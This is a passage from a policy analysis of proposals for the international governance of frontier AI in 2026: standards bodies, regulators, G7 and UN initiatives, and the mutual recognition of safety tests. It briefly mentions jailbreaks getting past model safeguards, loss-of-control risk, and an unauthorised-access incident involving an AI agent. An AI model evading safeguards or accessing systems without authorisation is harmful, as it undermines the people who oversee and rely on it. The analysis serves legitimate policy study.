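|---|---|---|
| Test method | Well | Add its own languages and threats |
| Definition of an incident | Well | Set a deadline and a contact point |
| Audit of the developer's procedures | Fairly well | Check the auditor's competence and what the audit covered |
| Measured ability of an open-weight model | Fairly well | Repeat a sample of the tests |
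| Score for a closed model's safeguards | Poorly after any change | Match the version and ask for new tests |
| Verdict that the model is safe enough | Badly | Judge the risk itself |

One country can easily adopt another's test method because it can read the method, try it on another model and reject any part that doesn't suit its needs. It doesn't have to trust the other country's laboratory or share its attitude to risk. Accepting the other country's audit of a company's procedures requires more trust, but procedures usually change more slowly than models, and an auditor can describe them without revealing how to build a weapon.

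Governments can also share incident definitions easily, though they would have to word them carefully. The Medicare breach might not have counted as a critical safety incident under California's narrow definition, but a definition that covered any unauthorised access by an AI agent would have included it. Two countries could adopt the broader definition even if they disagreed completely about which models to allow.

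The verdict is different because it depends on all six premises. B could accept the verdict for a limited purpose, such as a short, closely monitored trial of a customer-service application that uses a fixed version of the model. If B accepted it for general release, B would be accepting A's guesses about how the model behaves outside tests and A's opinion of how much harm people in B should tolerate.

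When one country tests a frontier model's safeguards, its finding that a safeguard failed deserves more weight in another country than a finding that it held. This is because one working jailbreak proves that a safeguard can fail, while a thousand failed attacks don't rule out that the next one will succeed.

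## Who should set the common standard

Countries can adopt a shared test method more easily than they can accept each other's verdicts, but someone must first write the method, and someone with authority must set the limit that results have to meet. ISO and IEC are obvious candidates, though they usually take years to produce a standard. In 2026, company heads, ministers and researchers proposed bodies that would be faster or more powerful. The main choice is between an American body, a coalition of friendly countries and an institution linked to the United Nations.

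### An American body

The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all want the United States to go first. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind argues that the country "is well positioned, given its economic and technical standing". In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, published on 14 July, he proposes a standards body like FINRA, the private regulator that supervises American brokers. Brokers pay for FINRA, and the federal Securities and Exchange Commission oversees it. AI companies would probably pay for most of the new body, because testing needs expensive experts and a lot of computing power.

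The body would choose the benchmarks that determine whether a model counts as frontier and update its tests perhaps every quarter. At first it would write the tests in consultation with developers. Later it would add secret tests so that companies could not prepare their models for them. Developers would voluntarily submit models up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before deployment in the US market. If the danger grew, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers.

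Quarterly updates would suit frontier models far better than the five-year reviews common at ISO. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted the U.S.-led global AI watchdog he proposed to be running before the end of 2026, with a majority of independent board members, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). He called the June order against Anthropic's models "a bit of a wake-up call".

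Dario Amodei of Anthropic would give the government more power. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares frontier models with aircraft and proposes a regulator like the FAA. Outside testers would have to examine every model above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The testers could work for a government agency or private firms that the government authorises and inspects. The government could block or reverse a release only because of these risks, and there would be protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

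Amodei published his plan in June, two days before the Commerce Department restricted his company's models. Under the plan, Howard Lutnick could still have acted against Fable 5 because of its hacking ability, but he would have needed an outside assessment.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on CAISI instead. Its best argument is that the federal government has classified intelligence, weapons expertise and secure computers that no company can replicate. Once CAISI had enough staff, it would have to test the most capable models before release. It would also certify private assessors to check developers regularly. But CAISI would only recommend changes, "not … approve or block deployments". The developer would make the decision and publish its response to the findings.

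If CAISI missed the legal deadline because it lacked staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. Congress could therefore undermine the compulsory test by underfunding CAISI. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes the related criticism that most of what the plan needs does not exist yet and that policymakers, not OpenAI, would have to build much of it.

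OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed an international forum in the Financial Times on 1 July. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) quotes his plan for a US-led group of governments and independent experts. It would set standards, analyse risks impartially and make the technology available to countries and companies that "participate and follow the rules". One precedent he cites is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which the United States and the Soviet Union both supported while they were building up their nuclear arsenals. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) says the forum would certify countries and companies, and use access to AI models and markets to put pressure on them.

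| Plan | Who tests | Who certifies | Who may block a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | The body, with federal agencies and national laboratories | The body passes or fails the model | Nobody at first; later, a model that failed could not enter the US market |
| Amodei's regulator | A federal agency or authorised private firms | The government authorises private testers | The government |
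| OpenAI's blueprint | CAISI, with private assessors for regular checks | CAISI certifies the assessors, not the models | Nobody; the developer decides |
| Altman's forum | Not settled | The forum certifies countries and companies | Not settled; the forum could deny access to those who break the rules |

David Sacks, the White House adviser who defended the June order, objects to any such regulator. In Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), he compares the regulator to the American offices that issue driving licences, notorious for their queues. He expects models to wait in line for approval, which would handicap American companies against Chinese ones that face no such constraint.

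Time limits partly address this. Hassabis proposes a limit of 30 days for a review, and OpenAI wants the law to set a deadline. Hassabis would also test Chinese models, but only before they are deployed in the United States, so a Chinese developer could still sell elsewhere without waiting. A month's delay seems a small handicap unless the testers find something serious, and then most people would want the delay.

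Critics also fear *regulatory capture*, in which large companies shape the rules to suit themselves. Axios points out that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to handle a complicated certification process, while startups and open-source developers would struggle with it. Hassabis would exempt all models below the frontier and give independent experts most of the board's seats. The exemption would protect a university laboratory, but not a startup that built a frontier model on a small budget.

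Other governments have a different complaint, which is that neither Hassabis nor Amodei gives them a vote on the American test. They would get even less than foreign companies. ITPro's *Google DeepMind boss Demis Hassabis issues call to action on AI safety* notes that the only incentive Hassabis offers those companies is access to the US market. That would matter a great deal to a company with many American customers and very little to one with none.

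A good test is useful abroad even to countries that had no vote on it, because any country can copy a published method. But the White House has kept its existing evaluation framework secret, and in September it also asked companies to withhold new models from the British institute. Other governments therefore have little reason to expect openness from an American body.

Altman's forum also has an enforcement problem. SiliconANGLE observes that inspectors can walk through a nuclear plant, but outsiders can hardly see into the data centres where companies train models. OpenAI's blueprint offers a partial answer by suggesting that the Network of government institutes could gradually develop ways to check whether companies and countries are using the safeguards they agreed to. The Network's published guidance does not cover such checks.

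### The companies' own authority

The White House considered a FINRA for AI, at least for a while. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, cite a Bloomberg report from July that officials were reviewing such a proposal and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. According to Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026), the SEC would have overseen the new body because no other federal agency has explicit legal authority to delegate powers to a self-regulator. That would have been odd, since the SEC's expertise is in financial markets, not biological weapons or hacking.

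A draft executive order then failed to win enough support inside the administration. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) relays a report by The Information that the three companies decided to go ahead with a standards body without government oversight. They tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI and hoped to launch it by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers are unknown.

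The comparison between the Standards Authority and FINRA is weak unless the Authority has similar powers. American law requires most firms that trade securities for the public to join FINRA, and the SEC approves most of its rules. FINRA can fine or expel its members, and an expelled broker can lose its whole business. If the Standards Authority expelled a developer, the developer would lose a seal of approval but could keep selling its models.

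The companies still have a decent case for starting now. If three competitors agreed on how to test a model before release, they would have done something that governments have not managed since Seoul. A common text would also be useful immediately, because the auditors that companies hire under the White House Accord have no shared document to work from. The Standards Authority could write one.

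Any body that set the common standard would have competition. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists several industry groups the company already takes part in, including the Frontier Model Forum, which it helped found, and a newer effort called Appia. If each group published its own practices, an auditor, or the company paying the auditor, could choose among them.

According to Stan, Bill Gates said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI. The companies had apparently thought so too, because they first wanted a body with federal oversight.

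### A coalition of countries

Amodei also makes the most detailed argument for a coalition. He thinks advanced AI will soon be the main source of military and economic power, so he argues that democracies should build it together "according to their common values". Members would share chips and chip-making equipment and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules, so that companies could follow compatible standards and regulators could learn from each other. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs. The coalition would begin with like-minded democracies and later admit any country prepared to meet its standards.

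Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) reports that G7 leaders, over lunch at Evian on 17 June, discussed an international forum, possibly under American leadership, that could set standards for advanced models. Chris Lehane of OpenAI, which had proposed the forum, said afterwards that countries and businesses had been "coalescing" around the idea, but the leaders did not include it in their statement on frontier AI.

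Canada has suggested a more specific body, a "technology stability board" that would evaluate models before release. Its AI minister, Evan Solomon, said on 22 September that he had spoken to his G7 counterparts about the idea that day, but he did not report an agreement. BNN Bloomberg's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization* (2026) adds that Prime Minister Mark Carney had compared such a body to the Financial Stability Board a week earlier. That board, which the G20 set up in 2009, coordinates financial regulators. Its members agree on common policies and review one another's progress, but the board has no legal power over them and does not inspect banks itself. A board that tested models would be considerably harder to create because it would need laboratories, security clearances and contracts with developers.

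President Emmanuel Macron favours a platform of democracies. The closest example so far is the Paris Declaration of November, though it is imperfect because Bahrain signed it and the United States did not. Its signatories have promised a common framework, but it does not exist yet.

Britain plans to raise international AI norms at the G20 when it holds the presidency in 2027. The G20 includes China, India and the United States, so this would widen the coalition but make agreement harder.

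Most of these proposals have no way to make companies comply. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommends that G7 leaders take up the companies' proposal for common standards, but with governments and civil society helping to write them, governments overseeing the process, and the resulting standards made enforceable. Otherwise, Brookings argues, "the outcome is only a suggestion, not a standard". That overstates the point, because many companies follow voluntary ISO standards, but a developer with a dangerous and very profitable model would have a strong reason to ignore a voluntary limit.

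Brookings offers two precedents from finance. The G7 founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to write standards against money laundering, and a country that fails to meet them can end up on a blacklist that makes foreign banks wary of dealing with it. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision writes standards for banks' capital, which national regulators then enforce. (Brookings says that G7 leaders created the committee after the 2008 crisis. In fact it dates from 1974, though its Basel III standards did follow the crisis.)

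Both bodies separate writing a standard from enforcing it, so no country had to give an international official power over its banks. The FATF's history also somewhat weakens the objection that a coalition would drive China away, since the FATF started with the G7 and admitted China in 2007. But Amodei's coalition would try to deny China the chips that its members use, which would give Beijing less reason to adopt the coalition's safety rules later. The FATF had not tried to keep its members' equipment from China in its early years.

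Brookings would have the standards cover competition too, for example by requiring that firms that build applications get fair access to computing power. It argues that purely technical standards would solve the companies' problems while letting governments only look as if they were acting. The argument has some force, but governments that have failed to agree on a limit for biological risk are unlikely to agree sooner if they must also settle competition policy.

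### An institution linked to the United Nations

The leaders who signed the Call for Control of Frontier AI Models in September asked UN members to explore a new international institution. The case for a worldwide body is that nobody can opt out of the risk. Yoshua Bengio told the UN Security Council on 23 September that individual countries could not contain the dangers of frontier AI, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). Hall and several co-authors call for an international AI agency in *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action*. They accept that Altman's forum would be better than letting every country improvise, but think the technology is too important to leave to a handful of companies or powerful states.

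#### The Security Council meeting

France, which held the Council's presidency in September, called the 23 September meeting. BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports that executives from three AI companies spoke: Altman, Amodei and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face. According to Zhang (2026), in *China's AI firms DeepSeek, Moonshot invited to attend UN Security Council meeting*, Reuters had also expected speakers from the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, but Xinhua's Chinese-language report lists neither among the invited speakers.

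The speakers asked governments for different things. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bengio asked for licensing of frontier AI, a common definition of AI incidents, and a shared system for reporting them. Altman asked for common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks. Amodei suggested narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and systems that states could use to evaluate frontier models. Such a ban goes beyond the coalition in his June essay, because it would be of little use without China and Russia.

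The permanent members were further apart. The table follows Xinhua's Chinese-language report.

| Country | Position |
|---|---|
| France | States should write rules together within the UN and build a global mechanism for governing AI |
| United Kingdom | Governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent; the benefits depend on regulation |
| China | Countries should cooperate and give development and security equal weight |
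| United States | Rapid progress is no reason to press the pause button |
| Russia | Each state should decide its own controls; talks should be between governments and proceed by consensus |

Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, spoke for the United States. A year earlier he had told the Council that his government rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. The Trump administration has cooperated bilaterally with Britain, China and others, but it does not want a new global structure with authority over American companies. Russia's position would also limit such a structure by leaving the controls to each state.

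The Security Council can make decisions that bind every UN member, which no other body discussed in this section can do. But each of the five permanent members has a veto, so the Council could not impose a standard on American or Chinese developers against their governments' wishes.

#### The UN panel and dialogue

The UN already has two smaller bodies for AI, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). The panel has 40 members from all the UN's regions and is co-chaired by Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa. In July it presented its first report at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. The co-chairs made no policy recommendations because they feared these would politicise the panel's evidence.

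The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, scientists and civil society. Its current mandate ends with its next session, in New York in May 2027. The Dialogue received more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Governments were the only group to rank building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A UN institution would therefore face pressure from its members to spend more time on access and training, which many of them need, and less on testing the models of a few American and Chinese companies.

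Finlay and Costa Rica's technology minister, Paula Bogantes Zamora, argue in *We co-led the UN's dialogue on safe and secure AI* (Finlay, 2026) that the UN can act before anyone creates a new agency. They led the Dialogue's work on safety and note that 170 countries took part. They want the UN to draw up a common baseline from existing texts, including the Seoul commitments, the G7's Hiroshima code, and ISO and NIST standards. They also propose a formal channel from the scientific panel to the negotiators and a fund so that poorer countries can attend.

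A baseline like this could be ready fairly soon because writing it would mostly mean compiling existing documents. But Finlay and Bogantes Zamora also want independent testers to check new systems against agreed thresholds. None of the documents they list contains a common threshold for frontier models, so someone would still have to negotiate one.

Tanner and colleagues describe a private discussion in July among people who follow these negotiations. The participants doubted that the General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on particular subjects. One participant thought the UN could best serve by coordinating the work of other institutions.

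The concentration of computing power in two countries explains much of the UN's difficulty. Its scientific panel found that the United States has about 75% of the capacity of the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15%. All other countries share the remaining 10%, so a standard supported by the other 191 UN members could still leave out nearly every frontier model.

#### What China proposes

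China's government has supported a UN role since 2023. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of that year backs UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI, calls for a larger voice for developing countries and opposes exclusive groups. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, also appealed for unity at the Security Council. ITPro reports that China has called for a global organisation open to all countries instead of one under American leadership.

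Meanwhile, China is building its own organisation. Premier Li Qiang proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. Chinese officials present it as a way to help countries develop their own AI. The participants in the July discussion were sceptical. They noted that no Western country and few African ones had signed, and some thought the organisation was for show and lacked clear commitments.

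China has shown more interest in technical work than that description suggests. Zhang reports that Chinese authorities published version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework on 14 September, with an updated classification of risks and new recommendations for countermeasures. In July a Chinese research academy invited organisations worldwide to pool their evaluation methods and benchmarks, according to Tanner and colleagues. Chinese law also uses some of the same risk categories as the international safety reports, including misuse and malfunction. These shared categories would make it easier to compare definitions with China, but they don't show whether Chinese officials would let foreigners test an unreleased model.

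### Proposals that begin with testing

Some researchers would start with shared testing methods and add political authority later, or only where the tests found danger. *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI* (Gruetzemacher et al., 2023) proposes a membership organisation of developers and independent evaluators. The paper argues that there are too few evaluators, that they are too similar and divide the work badly, and that they face perverse incentives, for instance when they depend on a developer for business. A consortium could share out the work and coordinate the response to a dangerous result.

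One objection to a consortium is that developers would help run the organisation that judges them. But companies will have influence under any design, because evaluators cannot test an unreleased model without its developer, and a consortium at least brings together several competitors and evaluators. This is a reasonable argument for letting a consortium choose test methods, but a weaker one for letting it decide what happens after a bad result.

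*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty with much stronger powers. It would set a computing threshold above which auditors would examine a developer's models, information security and management. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it found the risk unacceptable. The treaty is "conditional" because development above the threshold could continue unless the network paused it.

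A pause that binds everyone removes the usual argument that stopping would let a competitor win. But the United States would have to let an international network halt an American company's work, and China, which does not belong to the existing Network, would have to accept the same for its own companies. The institutes in that Network have also avoided setting limits.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) comes closest to proposing mutual recognition. Microsoft develops AI and sells access to other companies' models, so it would save money if one test satisfied several governments. It nevertheless accepts a substantial burden by asking governments to make their own testing compulsory before the most advanced models are released, and to prepare legal powers to restrict the most dangerous capabilities.

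Microsoft recommends that governments first align their test specifications, rules of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and carry out joint tests. They could then recognise one another's credible assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". This order is sensible and resembles how the FDA and European inspectors came to rely on each other. But very few results on frontier models would meet Microsoft's condition today.

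### Where the proposals part

| Proposal | Legal force | Who runs it | China's place | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Voluntary, then compulsory for the US market | Mostly industry money, federal oversight | Chinese models would face the same test in the US | White House draft order stalled |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Voluntary, as far as is known | Companies | None known | Launch planned by early 2027 |
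| Amodei's US regulator | Binding | Government | None | Proposal |
| Technology stability board | Not settled | Governments | Not settled | Talks between ministers |
| Paris Declaration | Voluntary | Governments and companies | Has not signed | Signed, but no common framework yet |
| Institution in the Call | Not settled | UN members | Could join; has not signed the Call | Idea for UN members to explore |
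| China's cooperation organisation | No clear commitments | Governments | Leads it | 29 countries signed the founding agreement |
| Conditional treaty | Binding | Network of institutes | Would have to join | Academic proposal |

**Binding or voluntary.** Hassabis and Amodei disagree more about when to make standards binding than about whether to do so. Hassabis wants proof that the tests work before a failed test can keep a model off the market. The Network's experience supports him, since changing the prompt or the limit on answer length was enough to move a score by several points. Amodei thinks the risks are already here and policy is at least a year behind. Governments could address much of both concerns by making the test compulsory now and setting the pass mark later. OpenAI's blueprint would make testing compulsory, but its escape clause for missed deadlines would have to be removed.

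A small group of countries can act faster than the UN. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 in less than two weeks, while the UN Dialogue meets once a year. A small group is therefore the better choice for responding to a new kind of cyberattack, but its members may overlook dangers that mainly affect other countries, such as weak safeguards in Kiswahili. The group could write the method and invite every country to add tests for its own languages and infrastructure, without needing 193 governments to agree on a text.

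**Public or industry-run.** Companies have the models, the money and many of the experts. Microsoft therefore wants governments to build on industry's existing practices but keep control of the requirements and the important decisions. Public control also matters if other countries are to rely on the results. Under a mutual recognition agreement, a foreign regulator that doubted an auditor could complain to a government, but it would have no government to complain to about the Standards Authority's auditors.

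**Whether to include China.** A standard that only Western developers follow will not cover a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download. But including China would make it harder to share working jailbreaks or weapons tests, and few Western governments would accept Chinese certificates for biological safeguards. Western allies could keep the secret tests among themselves while China and the United States separately agreed on a common definition of an AI incident, a list of national contact points and Amodei's proposed ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. The ban would be the hardest of these to verify, since a state could break it in a laboratory unknown to inspectors.
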